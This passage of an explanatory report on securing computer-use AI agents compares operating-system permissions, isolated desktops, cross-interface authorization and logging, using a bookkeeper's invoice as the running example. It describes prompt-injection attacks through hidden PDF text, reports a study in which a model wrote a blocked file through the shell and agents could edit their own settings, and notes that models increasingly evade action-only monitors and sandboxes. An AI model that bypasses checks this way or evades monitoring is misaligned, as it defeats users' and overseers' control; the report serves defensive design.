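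She is better off on the Mac, where she can still give any agent access through the override. But the extra steps are harder for her than for other people. Nine clicks take a few seconds with a steady hand, but they can take several minutes for someone who selects each button with a switch. She also has to read a warning that the tool she depends on may delete her data and monitor everything she does. A recognised screen reader can do similar things, but its user only has to choose whether to allow it.

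If Apple opened the easier route to every agent that some disabled person finds useful, it would probably have to open it to all agents, and malware could then get in by claiming to be one. In the Linux proposal that Ådahl summarised, the user instead turns a tool on in the accessibility settings. Apple could let the bookkeeper mark her agent as assistive there and still let her choose which programs it may control. This would leave the decision to the user, who knows what the agent is for. A scammer could talk someone through changing the same setting, so it would still need a clear warning.

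### Narrower access or a better warning

A warning appears once, before the agent has done anything. When the agent encounters a false instruction in a PDF three weeks later, the bookkeeper's nine clicks do not protect her, however carefully she read the dialog.

A list of permitted programs still applies at that point. If the hidden text contains an instruction to email the latest bank statement, and she has allowed the agent to control only the PDF viewer and the accounting program, macOS should refuse when the agent tries to operate Mail, even if the model doesn't detect the trick and she isn't watching.

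The list still leaves some risks. If her accounting program is a website, she has to allow the browser, which also gives the agent access to the tab where her bank is open. Inside the accounting program, the agent can still change a supplier's account number or submit 12,400.00. If she has also given it Full Disk Access, it can read the statement without controlling any program. Choosing programs reduces ambient authority a great deal for an agent with a well-defined job, but much less for one meant to do anything she asks.

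The list limits which programs a utility can control, but for simple utilities it would be better to limit what they can do in each program. Maccy only needs to paste, though it must be able to do so in every program, so a paste-only permission would be safer. Tsai wants a similar option for files that would let software read them without changing them. Neither permission would remove every danger, since an agent can leak a file it can only read, but honest developers would no longer have to request powers they don't want.

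Choosing what to allow is also harder than clicking OK. The bookkeeper has to know that the agent will need the PDF viewer. If she leaves it out, the agent will fail, possibly without either of them understanding why. Kevin Grant, a developer Tsai quotes, doubts that developers will test every combination a user might allow, and would rather have the program propose the set it needs. Mac permissions can also malfunction. Tsai still gets requests for help from customers who add a program to the list but don't see it appear there, and some have had to reinstall macOS. A person who can't tell a missing permission from a broken one will be tempted to override everything to see if that helps.

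Private Folders suggests a better arrangement, where a program requests the access it needs and the user approves only that. Apple could do the same for programs that control other programs. A clipboard manager's needs never change, so it could ask when the user installs it. An agent often can't know what it needs until it has a task, so it would have to ask then. If the user told it to "copy this invoice", for example, it would request control of two programs. The user could compare the request with the task and notice if the agent also asked for Mail, which the task didn't seem to need.

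This works only while someone is there to answer the requests, and if they come too often, people will agree out of habit. It wouldn't help Steinberger, who wants to start an agent and walk away. The risk on his Mac is already limited in another way, since the agent can't leak mail or messages that were never on it.

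## Giving an agent its own desktop

Steinberger's Mac, which has nothing on it to protect, is already a separate desktop for his agent. Few people will buy a second computer for an agent. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026), a paper on copying live desktops for agents, calls a dedicated machine "expensive, inconvenient, and disconnected from the user's real working state". Software can provide the separation more cheaply, with a second login session, a container, a virtual machine or a rented computer in a data centre.

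### What each form still shares

The four forms run here from the weakest separation to the strongest:

| Form | What the agent and the user still share | What the agent lacks at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Second login session | Operating system, hardware, programs installed for everyone, folders open to both accounts | The user's open windows, clipboard, mouse and keyboard |
| Container with a virtual display | The operating system's kernel, hardware | The user's programs and files as well |
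| Virtual machine | Hardware | The user's kernel as well |
| Hosted remote computer | Only online accounts and services that both can reach | Everything on the user's machine |

Running the agent in a separate session prevents some of the problems described so far. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) lists the desktop, clipboard and input devices among the resources that a session isolates. The agent therefore can't send a stray click into the bookkeeper's email window, as it could when the two shared a desktop at the same integrity level.

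Containers and second sessions both rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to confine the agent. A kernel flaw could let the agent out of either, so the order of those two rows depends a good deal on their configuration. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so the hypervisor, the software that divides the physical machine, has to fail before the agent can reach the user's system.

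A stronger boundary usually takes more computing resources to run or copy. Huang and colleagues describe full virtual machines as too heavy to copy often. In June 2026, Microsoft was planning to add micro-VMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines that take fewer resources. It said the reason was that AI models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

The hosted computer protects the user's machine best, but the user has to move the data to the company that runs the computer and trust that company with it.

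### Windows agent workspace

Agent workspace is Microsoft's version of the second session. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced it on 16 October 2025 along with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in ordinary programs. Testers in the Windows Insider programme began receiving Copilot Actions a month later, according to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025).

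The feature is off until an administrator turns it on. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), turning it on enables it for everyone who uses the computer, including people with standard accounts.

Windows then gives each agent its own standard account, without administrator rights, and runs the agent in a separate session under that account. File permissions apply to the agent much as they would to another person with a login on the same PC. Some known problems in the preview stem from Windows treating the agent as another user. Anyone who tries to shut down while Copilot is working may see a warning that "someone else is still using this PC", and on some company machines, profiles for the agent's accounts remain after the agent has finished.

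The agent can open any program installed for all users, so it could start the accounting program. An administrator can prevent this by installing the program only for particular people. If the agent did open it, it would probably see a login screen, because programs tend to keep saved logins in the user's own profile, most of which the agent can't access.

Six folders in the profile are the exception: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the original design, turning on the feature gave agents read and write access to all six. This fitted poorly with the principles Microsoft published in the same October post, under which an agent would get only the resources the user had explicitly allowed. The news site Windows Latest (2025) pointed out at launch that the agent could also use all the installed programs available to the user.

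In December 2025 Microsoft changed the folder rule. Starting with preview build 26100.7344, Windows prompts the user for consent when an agent requests access to the folders. Each agent also has a settings page where the user can choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow". Microsoft's page gives no reason for the change.

The new rule is better, but each option still applies to all six folders together, as Microsoft describes them. If the supplier's PDF is in Downloads and the bank statement is in Documents, letting the agent read the PDF also seems to let it read the statement and overwrite both files. The bookkeeper could choose "Never allow" and put the PDF in a public folder, which agent accounts can read anyway, but everyone else with an account on the PC could read it too.

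Microsoft justifies the second session partly by claiming that, for common operations, it is "more efficient than a full virtual machine such as Windows Sandbox", with memory and processor use that rise and fall with activity. Microsoft gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible because a second session doesn't have to start a second copy of Windows.

In June 2026, Microsoft's page still described agent workspace as an experimental preview. By then the company was also working on a more general system for containing agents.

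### Execution Containers and Cloud PCs

With Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a developer writes a policy listing the files and network destinations an agent may use, and Windows enforces it with whichever kind of container suits the job. The agent can't change the policy to give itself access to another folder.

MXC's lightest kind of isolation confines a single process inside the user's own environment. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot uses it to restrict the code that the model writes and runs. MXC can also create a session with its own account, as agent workspace does, and Windows then attributes activity in that session to the agent's identity.

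The initial release of the session version, which Microsoft presented in June, would support only non-interactive sessions. This was a serious limitation for a computer-use agent, which could run commands in such a session but would presumably have no desktop on which to open an accounting program and press Submit. Session isolation also required a test build of Windows, according to Microsoft's GitHub repository for the project.

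MXC had other problems that summer. InfoQ (2026), a site for software developers, reported that Microsoft's documentation warned against treating MXC's profiles as security boundaries yet, because some policies were known to allow too much. The filter on outgoing network traffic also didn't work. Microsoft had promised that agent workspace, by contrast, rested on recognised security boundaries that the company would defend.

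MXC became generally available in October. The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may change the site's files and read the production server's configuration, but the container blocks any edit to that configuration, regardless of how the model assesses the edit. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that companies would "soon" be able to manage the process containers centrally through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026) reported that Microsoft presented MXC at its Ignite conference in November as a way for companies to govern their agents.

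Windows 365 for Agents, which lends Cloud PCs to agents, is a more settled choice for a company whose agent has to click in ordinary Windows programs. It is generally available, and Licensing School's *GA of Windows 365 for Agents* gives the price as $0.40 per hour of use, plus $5 a month for a machine that is always available. At the hourly rate, ten minutes of work on an invoice would cost about seven cents.

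Two additions announced in November make the service more useful but weaken its isolation. Microsoft says a preview feature lets agents on Cloud PCs reach applications on a company's own premises. The invoice agent may well need this, because many accounting programs run there, but the Cloud PC is then no longer cut off from the company's internal systems. Microsoft is also testing persistent Cloud PCs, which are kept between tasks, in a private preview. They suit long-running work but give up some of the protection of a reset after every task, which removes anything a bad instruction has left behind.

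### Isolation with an accessibility interface

An isolated agent can still use the accessibility interface. *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), an environment Alibaba built for training and testing computer-use agents, relies on both isolation and this interface. In each task, an agent is given a running program and must write a working copy of it. The agent could simply copy the source code if it could read it, so the designers had to let it operate the program without giving it access to the program's files.

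The agent runs under a dedicated account with few rights, and ordinary file permissions keep the original program's code and the hidden tests out of its reach. On desktop systems, the agent explores the program through screenshots, injected input and the accessibility tree. It also has a folder to write in and the tools to build its copy. Before each run, software tests the isolation from inside the agent's account, and a failed check invalidates the run.

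The accessibility interface is usually a gap that lets one program get at another. Here the designers isolated the agent and made the interface one of the few ways it can reach other programs. With the same arrangement in an office, the invoice agent could fill in the accounting form but couldn't open the program's database file. It could still type the wrong amount, 12,400.00, into the form, because the interface doesn't check whether amounts are correct.

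On Ubuntu, a network filter applies only to the agent's account, while on macOS and Windows a firewall blocks outgoing traffic from the whole machine unless a rule allows it. A machine-wide block is fine for a test machine, but a bookkeeper who shared her PC with the agent would lose her own connection, so Ubuntu's method would suit a shared computer better.

*RECREATIONWORLD* acknowledges that an agent on Android could in principle recover the original app's installed package. The designers haven't confirmed a network filter there, and they rely on removing credentials and supplying software that works offline. They can't hide a website's code, because the site has to send it to the browser for the page to work. They protect the hidden tests and cap the score at 10% if they detect that an agent has repackaged the original.

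The designers left out applications that depend mainly on a login or a remote service, so the agents never had access to a person's account that they could misuse. This is a larger limitation for anyone hoping to apply the design in an office.

Agents on isolated desktops could still do long pieces of work, with runs of up to 20 hours. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 58.1% but passed every programmatic test on only 2.8% of the tasks.

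The experiment also suggests that a separate desktop adds little to the cost of running an agent. On 39 Windows tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 took 4.12 hours per task and used an estimated $90.50 of model time. A Cloud PC for that long would cost about $1.65. The proportion will differ for office work, since writing a program takes far more reasoning than entering an invoice, but the cost of computer time is unlikely to deter a company.

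### Copying a live desktop

An empty desktop is safe partly because it contains none of the user's work. TClone, built by Huang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, instead copies the user's current desktop, including its open programs, and gives the copy to the agent.

The researchers first measured how much of a computer an agent needs. An unrestricted machine gave its programs access to over 100,000 files and more than 400 system calls, which are the requests a program can make to the kernel. On tasks from OSWorld, the agent used roughly a quarter of those calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available. A person doing the same tasks also needed only a small part of the machine.

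This is good evidence that an agent doesn't need access to the whole computer. It is less useful for deciding what access to remove, because the count comes from completed tasks, and an agent meant to do anything its user asks will need a different small set of files for later tasks. Even a small set can be dangerous if it includes a single bank statement.

TClone keeps the user's own desktop inside a container. To copy it, TClone briefly freezes the container and records which processes are running, how they relate to one another and what they have open. It then builds a sibling container and recreates the processes there. The two containers share memory at first. When a program in either container changes a page of memory, the kernel gives that program a private copy of the page (copy-on-write). TClone handles the file system similarly. Each container runs its own display, because the picture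 changes constantly and sharing it would save little.

TClone copies no memory contents during the freeze, so the length of the freeze doesn't depend on how much memory or disk the desktop uses. TClone does the slow step, writing a lasting copy to storage, in the background after the user's programs have resumed.

Huang and colleagues compared TClone with KVM, which runs virtual machines on Linux, and with CRIU, a tool that saves running processes and restores them later. TClone made copies up to 4.9 times as fast as KVM and 3.4 times as fast as CRIU. Whole tasks finished up to 1.9 times as fast as with KVM and 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU. The smaller gain makes sense because the agent still had to wait for GPT-5.5 to decide each step. With KVM and CRIU, copying was so slow that waiting for the model took less than half of the total time.

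This speed required changes to the Linux kernel and CRIU, and the person's own work must also run in a container. An ordinary Windows office therefore can't use this approach yet.

Fast copies let an agent undo mistakes. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, TClone can return the agent's container to an earlier version without changing the user's. An agent can also try several approaches at once, each in its own copy, and keep the one that works. The user's desktop changes only when TClone "commits" a chosen copy to it.

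The accounting server, however, is outside all the copies of the desktop. If three copies each press Submit, the server will hold three invoices, even after two of the copies are discarded. Huang and colleagues recognise this problem and say parallel search can multiply it. TClone can restrict effects outside the container and require approval before it commits sensitive changes, but somebody still has to write the rule that treats Submit as an outside effect.

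A copy of the live desktop also includes the user's logged-in sessions. This makes the copy useful, because the agent can, for example, continue a half-finished invoice in an accounting program that is already signed in. But it also gives the agent access to an open bank tab unless a policy removes it. TClone can apply a stricter security profile to the agent's copy. Without one, the copy protects the user's files from damage far better than it protects the user's accounts from misuse.

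### What a misled agent can still do

None of these boundaries makes a model less likely to follow a false instruction. Microsoft's agent workspace gives the agent its own account and session, but Microsoft still warns users about prompt injection.

In the web-calendar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, attacks succeeded about as often as the agent completed its intended task. A separate desktop would presumably have changed little, because the agent would still have read the same page and could have clicked the same things.

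A virtual machine can work as intended and still not prevent an agent from misusing the access it has been given. Suppose a supplier's PDF contains a hidden line that gives a new bank account number for payments. An agent in a virtual machine with one file, one login and access to one website can still change the number, because the login allows that, and the next payment goes to a thief.

Here, restricting the agent's login helps more than strengthening the boundary around the desktop. If the company gives the agent an account that can draft invoices but can't edit suppliers or approve payments, the false instruction fails inside the accounting program. Microsoft's principles for agents similarly call for privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound". However, the accounting program has to offer such an account, and someone has to set it up.

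File and network access are most dangerous together, because an agent needs both to leak a bank statement. Many ordinary tasks also need both, which is why InfoQ singled out the missing filter on outgoing traffic in the early version of MXC. When an agent has been compromised, data often leaves the machine.

A list of permitted network destinations limits where the agent can send data. If only the accounting site is on the list, the agent can't upload the statement to a stranger's server. The list offers less protection if the permitted service can send messages or share files, as many can, because the agent could leak the statement through that service while connecting only to an approved address.

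Isolation still limits the possible damage to roughly what the user or the IT department has brought onto the separate desktop, which for a single invoice may be only a few things.

### What the agent loses

It would be tedious to recreate the bookkeeper's own desktop, with its half-completed form, the supplier she has just looked up, and half a dozen programs signed in and arranged as she likes them. Moving the work to another desktop means installing the accounting program there, setting up a login, and buying another licence if the vendor requires one. If she has only one invoice to process, she would be quicker doing the work herself.

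Setting up a separate desktop for an agent is worth the trouble for a task like processing five hundred invoices a week, since each invoice needs the same program and login. Such work also rarely depends on what a person has open on their own screen. Microsoft says its business operations team uses Windows 365 for Agents to process high-volume transactions faster.

A separate desktop suits personal tasks less well. An agent asked to sort out somebody's inbox needs access to it, and the inbox holds most of what a thief would want. The separate desktop still protects the rest of the computer, but that is the less valuable part, and setting up the desktop takes considerable work. Copying the user's existing desktop avoids that work, as Huang and colleagues would argue, but it also gives the agent access to everything else that was open.

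The loss is greatest for someone who uses an agent as assistive technology. The bookkeeper with a tremor may want help partway through a task in the program she is using, and then want to carry on herself. An agent on another desktop can do a whole job for her, but it has to work in her session to press the one button she is struggling with.

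## Limiting an agent inside the user's own session

An agent has to work on the bookkeeper's real desktop to press the button she is struggling with, and two layers of permission limit what it can do. The operating system decides whether the agent's program may see and control other programs at all, and the agent's program then applies its own rules about which of them the model may use.

### Two layers of permission

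When OpenAI's Codex runs on a Mac, macOS enforces the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions, and Codex separately enforces its own "app approvals", which determine which programs the model can work in. A false instruction in a supplier's PDF can change what the model requests, but it doesn't change the list of approved programs.

Training is a weaker safeguard than either layer. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid trading stocks and entering sensitive data, but warns users that this training does not replace blocking access to sensitive programs.

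If the agent program's rules fail because of a bug or a careless approval, only the permissions granted by the operating system still limit the agent. On a Mac, those permissions should keep the agent out of Mail only if the user has limited the new override to programs other than Mail. On Windows, ordinary programs can operate one another, so the agent program's rules may be all that keeps the agent out of the mail program.

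Some companies leave out the second layer. OpenWork's *use desktop apps* describes a Mac agent that needs the two macOS permissions and then shows "no additional chat or window approval prompts". The agent captures only the selected window, but it chooses that window itself.

A permission can also cover more than the user intended. When Claude Code runs in a terminal, Anthropic tells users to check that macOS lists the terminal program under Screen Recording. Other software started from the same terminal may then also be able to record the screen, and Claude's rules wouldn't apply to it.

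A permission granted for one purpose can also later serve another. Google's *Gemini for macOS* tells users to turn on Accessibility if they want its assistant to read full web pages and the files in a shared folder. Since November 2026, Gemini has also been able to operate the Mac. Someone who turned on Accessibility only for reading has presumably already given Gemini the macOS permission it needs to click and type.

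### The rules for Claude, Codex and Gemini

Claude Code asks for approval the first time it needs a program in a session. The prompt shows the requested programs, any extra access such as the clipboard, and the number of other programs Claude will hide. The user can allow the request for that session or deny it. In the desktop version, the user can also keep a list of programs that Claude is never allowed to use.

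Anthropic then limits what Claude can do in an approved program. Claude can look at browsers and trading platforms but not operate them, and it can click but not type in terminals and code editors. It has full control of other approved programs. Anthropic's help page for Cowork instead lists trading platforms as blocked by default. The difference matters because an agent that can only look at a trading account can still read the balance.

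Codex also asks before using a program, but the user can choose "Always allow", which lasts until they remove the program from a list in the settings. OpenAI bars Codex from automating terminals or Codex itself, and says Codex may ask again before a sensitive or disruptive action.

Gemini's version arrived on 19 November 2026. Friedman (2026) announced it for Google in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* as a way to automate repetitive tasks across programs and websites. According to Google's documentation, as described in *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026), users choose which programs Gemini may access, watch it in a live preview, and confirm sensitive operations.

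| | Claude | Codex | Gemini for Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting approval | No, each session starts afresh in Claude Code | "Always allow", until removed | "Always allow", across tasks |
| Control of an approved program | Viewing, clicking or full control, depending on its type | Full, with some prompts | Full, with some prompts |
| Terminals | Clicking only, after a warning | Barred | Google warns of higher risk |
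| Other programs | Claude Code hides their windows | Codex can't see or use them without approval | Gemini works in a background window |

Session approvals require an extra click from the bookkeeper each morning, but they expire, whereas an "Always allow" approval she gave for one invoice still applies to a different task next month. Cross notes that an agent's access grows as these lasting approvals accumulate.

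Hiding other windows keeps the email behind the accounting form out of the screenshot, so Claude can't read it or follow a false instruction in it. Claude Code also leaves its own terminal window out of screenshots so that text there can't feed back into the model. Gemini's background window mainly lets the bookkeeper keep working. It doesn't reduce what Gemini can reach in the programs she has allowed.

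Google also warns that Gemini can read login codes that appear in messaging programs. Many services send these codes to confirm that the person logging in has the account owner's phone. If a code also appears on the Mac, an agent with access to Messages could read it and complete the login without the owner.

According to Cross, Gemini backs up files during a task but deletes the backups within 24 hours or after a new prompt. If the bookkeeper starts the next job before checking the last one, she may be unable to undo a mistake.

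Some tasks don't need control of the screen. Google's earlier Mac agent, Spark, works on files in folders that the user links and can later unlink. One example in MacRumors' *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation* (2026) is pulling figures from saved invoices into a budget spreadsheet, a task for which access to one folder is enough.

### Invoices in a browser

Claude can only view browsers through screen control, so it would need browser tools to fill in a web-based accounting form. Anthropic's *Desktop application* describes a built-in browser with its own profile, which starts with none of the user's saved logins. The bookkeeper could sign in to only the accounting site there and keep her bank session in her own browser. Claude's Chrome extension, by contrast, shares the logins in her usual browser.

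In the built-in browser, the user approves sites individually, and each subdomain needs separate approval. This is narrower than Apple's list of programs, which treats the whole browser as one item. Classifiers also review Claude's clicks and typing on external sites, even if the user has turned off most other permission prompts. If a classifier flags an action, Claude has to ask the user. But the user can choose "Always allow" for a site, and a classifier could miss a wrong amount that looks like ordinary data entry.

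### Why terminals, file managers and settings are special

A list of approved programs does little to limit an agent if the list includes a terminal. By typing commands, the agent can start programs outside the list, read and change files, and send data over the network, so it can do much of what other programs do without opening their windows.

Code editors usually contain terminals, so Anthropic gives both the same warning, "Equivalent to shell access". It also warns that Finder, the Mac's file manager, can read or write any file, and that System Settings can change the system's configuration. These warnings don't block the programs.

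OpenAI's ban on terminals also stops the agent from bypassing the rules for Codex's command tool. Codex runs commands under a sandbox and approval settings, and typing the same command into an ordinary terminal window could avoid both. Similarly, an agent allowed to operate Codex itself might approve its own requests. Anthropic's click-only rule is looser. It stops Claude from typing a command in the terminal, but Claude can still click Run in a code editor.

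Finder is hard to avoid on a Mac because Claude also needs approval to use Finder when it clicks the desktop or the Dock. A bookkeeper who only wants Claude to open a PDF from the desktop therefore has to approve a program that can reach all her files. She could avoid this by opening the PDF for Claude.

An agent that can use System Settings can weaken the other limits on it. macOS protects some changes with prompts that agents can't answer, but it doesn't prompt for every change.

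### One action through several interfaces

Even a perfect rule for the accounting window wouldn't cover invoices recorded another way, and the company may also let software submit them through an API, a command or an import script. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem. In its example, a dialog checks whether an agent may grant someone access to a code repository, but a command that makes the same change skips the check.

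Applying the same policy to both routes solves only part of the problem. The routes may have different defaults, so an approval given for one could authorize a different action on the other. For example, an accounting form might save an invoice as a draft by default, while the API posts it immediately. The record could also change between approval and submission. And two actions that are harmless separately can leak data together if the agent reads a confidential document through one interface and sends its contents through another.

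Zhu and Wang start with the places where lasting changes happen, such as a ledger, and work backwards to list every route to them. Each route must pass a checkpoint. Formally, for every registered route *r*, with entry point *u* and final record *d*:

*V(π) ∩ Cut ≠ ∅ for every path π from u to d*

*V(π)* is the set of points along a path, and *Cut* is the set of checkpoints. The condition means that removing the checkpoints from the diagram would leave no path from the entry to the record.

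For an invoice, the protocol would then work like this:

1. Software translates the agent's action into a standard description of its effect. The ten fields include who is acting, the operation, the recipient, the quantity, the purpose and where the change will go.
2. A policy checks that description without regard to the interface. It also checks whether the action, together with earlier ones, would disclose confidential data.
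3. If the policy allows the action, the agent gets a single-use ticket tied to the exact effect, the route and the current state of the record.
4. Just before the ledger changes, the software translates the action again and compares everything with the ticket. Any mismatch stops the change.
5. The protocol reports success only after the ledger returns a matching receipt. Without one, the result is "indeterminate", because the change may already have happened.

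The policy decision for a given effect is the same on every route, but each ticket works on only one. If the agent gets a ticket for the form and tries to use it with the API, the protocol cancels the ticket and the agent has to request another. Both tickets carry the same identifier for the underlying request, so the ledger accepts only one of them. This would also help prevent the agent from submitting the invoice twice if a confirmation message is lost.

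Zhu and Wang prove that, under nine assumptions, the protocol confines agents to authorised effects. The hardest assumption to meet in practice is that the list of routes matches the deployed system exactly. The proof doesn't cover an old import script, for example, if the IT department forgot to list it.

#### The tests

The test system had 12 kinds of effect, such as recording a ledger entry, and each could be reached through five interfaces, making 60 routes. Zhu and Wang generated 1,732 scenarios and ran each through two versions of the software, one using direct calls and the other a queue. Of the 3,464 runs, 960 ended in an approved change, 2,312 in a refusal and 192 in a change after the agent obtained a new ticket. All the runs matched the expected result.

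They then simulated weaker protections on the same scenarios. A check on the graphical interface alone correctly handled all 480 legitimate requests but only the 96 forbidden ones that came through that interface, for a total of 576, or 33.3%. Applying one policy to all interfaces raised the total to 1,440, or 83.1%. The other 292 scenarios needed the ticket's additional checks: 96 switched routes, 96 changed the record after approval, and 100 combined permitted actions into a forbidden disclosure.

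Zhu and Wang also tested the system with deliberate faults. It rejected all 24 faulty route lists and all 720 faulty translations. It also gave the intended result in all 168 tests that changed or repeated something around the moment of submission. In 12 of these, the intended result was to report an uncertain outcome after a receipt went missing.

These results show that the software follows its specification. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in an office, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the rules for the correct answers, and no AI model operated a real program. The percentages also depend on how many scenarios of each type Zhu and Wang wrote. They haven't released the code or the scenarios, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

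The test software received a labelled form submission with all ten fields filled in, but a computer-use agent may send only a click at 640, 655. Somebody has to connect that click to the supplier and amount on the form, and the developer of the accounting program is best placed to do it. Zhu and Wang also say that shell access should offer only a fixed set of operations or stay outside the protected system. An unrestricted terminal doesn't fit the protocol because nobody can list in advance everything a command might do.

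### Treating the model as cooperative or hostile

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a more general criticism of agent software in *Ring-0 by Default*. Operating systems run their core at the processor's most privileged level, called ring 0, and run ordinary programs at a lower one because any program might be hostile. Li and colleagues argue that agent software has taken on many of an operating system's jobs, such as managing files and starting other agents, while treating the model as a cooperative component. The user's request and a stranger's document reach the same model, and whatever the model then requests can run with the user's full authority.

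To support this, they compared agents with a list of 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks. Eleven worked in essentially the same way in agents, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. Another 26 existed but depended on the model's behaviour or on a check that the agent could bypass. The remaining 14 worked differently in agents.

Li and colleagues judge protections by three criteria from a 1972 report by the security researcher James Anderson: a program can't bypass the check, it can't tamper with the check, and someone can verify that the check works. A rule written in the model's instructions meets none of these. The model may not follow the rule, and other text in the same input may contradict it.

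The experiments covered three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all using the same model. In Gemini CLI's least restricted mode, its file tool still blocked writes outside the project folder, but a shell command could write there. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. It was trying another way to finish its task, not responding to an attack.

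All three agents could also edit their own settings files in this mode. Li and colleagues didn't show that the changed settings took effect, but any product that stores its approvals in a file must still prevent the agent from adding programs to its own "Always allow" list. In all 45 runs, sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, could write outside the folder if and only if their parent could.

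Codex CLI and Claude Code can use a second model to review proposed actions. Both products blocked the action when the reviewing model returned an error or no response. But the reviewing model's input includes text written by the agent it is reviewing, and in Codex that includes the agent's justification. Li and colleagues didn't try to trick a reviewing model into approving a harmful action, so their results don't show how serious this weakness is.

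#### A reply

Li and colleagues find that a sandbox around the whole agent meets all three of Anderson's criteria. If the sandbox contains only what a task needs, a hostile model can't do much damage outside it, even if the agent has few protections inside. Operating systems treat many ordinary programs this way. For example, they protect other programs from a word processor without dividing the word processor itself into isolated parts.

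The count of missing mechanisms also makes the problem look more settled than it is. It gives equal weight to a missing debugger and a missing privilege boundary, and 84 of the verdicts are based only on analysis of designs and documentation. Of the 25 mechanisms tested in experiments, 16 matched the analysis, seven needed a more precise description and two changed category.

This reply works well for a coding agent in a container with one project. It works less well for software that handles content from strangers alongside private data, which is why Microsoft split Internet Explorer into processes with different rights. An agent in the bookkeeper's session is in a similar position. A sandbox that let it use her accounting program with her login would still let it submit a false invoice. Li and colleagues excluded computer-use agents from their study, but their argument seems stronger for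 an agent on her desktop than for the coding agents they tested.

Claude's and Codex's program approvals still have some use, because they operate outside the model, as Li and colleagues recommend. But they cover only one route, and they apply only to whole programs.

### Which checks see the invoice

Suppose the bookkeeper has approved the PDF viewer and the accounting program. The agent misreads the decimal point, types 12,400.00 and clicks Submit.

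| Check | What it examines | Does it recognise the submission? |
|---|---|---|
| macOS permission | Which program controls which | No |
| Claude's or Codex's approval | Which program the model wants to use | No |
| Prompt before a sensitive action | The action, as the agent software interprets it | Only if the software treats Submit as sensitive |
| Sandbox for commands | Files and connections a command uses | No, because a click isn't a command |
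| Accounting program | Login, supplier and amount | Yes, but it may not know that an agent acted |

Both permission layers work as designed here, and the wrong invoice still goes through.

If the company has also connected Claude to the accounting service directly, Claude could submit the invoice without touching the accounting window, because it tries such connectors before it uses the screen. The macOS permission and the approval for that window wouldn't apply. Even if the bookkeeper had denied Claude the window, Claude could still submit the invoice through the connector if the connector's own permissions allowed it.

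A check at the ledger would cover both the form and the connector. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, if the bookkeeper had authorised an invoice for 1,240.00, the ledger would reject 12,400.00 from either one. The check wouldn't help if the agent had shown her the wrong amount and she had approved it. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their protocol can't establish whether a person understood the request.

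The company could get some of this protection without the full protocol by configuring the accounting program to hold any invoice that exceeds the matching purchase order, however it arrives. Telling the model never to exceed the purchase order would be easier, but the agent could still misread the amount or act on a note in the PDF that the order has changed.

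## Logging what an agent did and telling its input from a person's

Suppose the wrong invoice goes through, and a month later the supplier points out that the company overpaid by 11,160.00. The accounting program's history shows that 12,400.00 was submitted under the bookkeeper's login at 10:14. She and the agent were both working in her session that morning, and she doesn't remember the invoice. Somebody has to work out which of them entered the amount and which pressed Submit.

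### Three records of one click

The records below are illustrative, with invented details. A company might keep all of them, or none.

```
Agent's screenshot log
10:14:07  left_click (640, 655)    screenshot_0412, taken 10:14:03

Agent's accessibility log
10:14:07  press  button "Submit"  window "New invoice"  request accepted

Operating system's event log
09:02:31  program started: agent   account: bookkeeper
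```

The last entry is more than an hour older than the others because operating systems don't normally log individual clicks. Windows, for example, logs sign-ins and can log each program that starts if an administrator turns that on.

| Question | Screenshot and coordinates | Accessibility action | Event log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent try to press? | Usually clear from the picture | Yes, if the label is right | No |
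| What amount was in the form? | Yes, if the digits are legible | Only if the log also stores the field's value | No |
| Did the invoice go through? | Only the next screenshot can show it | No, only that the program accepted the request | No |
| Who else could have acted? | No | No | Partly, from the accounts and programs active at the time |
| Was there a false instruction? | Possibly, if it was on the screen | No | No |

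The screenshot contains the most evidence. An investigator can see 12,400.00 in the Amount field, and perhaps the line of small type in the PDF that gave a false amount. But the screenshot was taken four seconds before the click, so it can't show whether the window moved in between. The log also has to include the size of the image the model received, or nobody can convert the model's coordinates to screen positions.

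The accessibility record is a line of text, so a supervisor can search a year of records for every press of "Submit". But the record relies on the label, so if a "Save draft" button has the accessible name "Submit" by mistake, the log will show a press of "Submit" when the agent only saved a draft. Records like Tactile's note whether a target came from the accessibility tree, text recognition or vision, so an investigator can at least tell whether to suspect the label.

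The agent's own program writes both of these records. A bug in it can leave out an action, and an agent that can write to the user's files may be able to alter a log stored among them. The Windows security log is the least detailed record but the hardest to tamper with, because Windows doesn't let ordinary programs edit it. A company can protect the more detailed records by copying them, as the agent works, to a server where the agent can't change them.

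If the agent's log records a press of Submit at 10:14:07, the agent very probably submitted the invoice. If it doesn't, the bookkeeper or another program may have pressed Submit, or the log may be missing an entry.

A list of actions also leaves out the reasons for them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models more often escaped detection by a monitor given only their actions.

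### Marks on injected input

An operating system can help tell an agent's input from a person's by marking input that comes from software. On Windows, a program that monitors the mouse and keyboard receives a flag with each injected event, and a second flag if the sender runs at a lower integrity level. On macOS, an event can carry the process ID of the program that created it.

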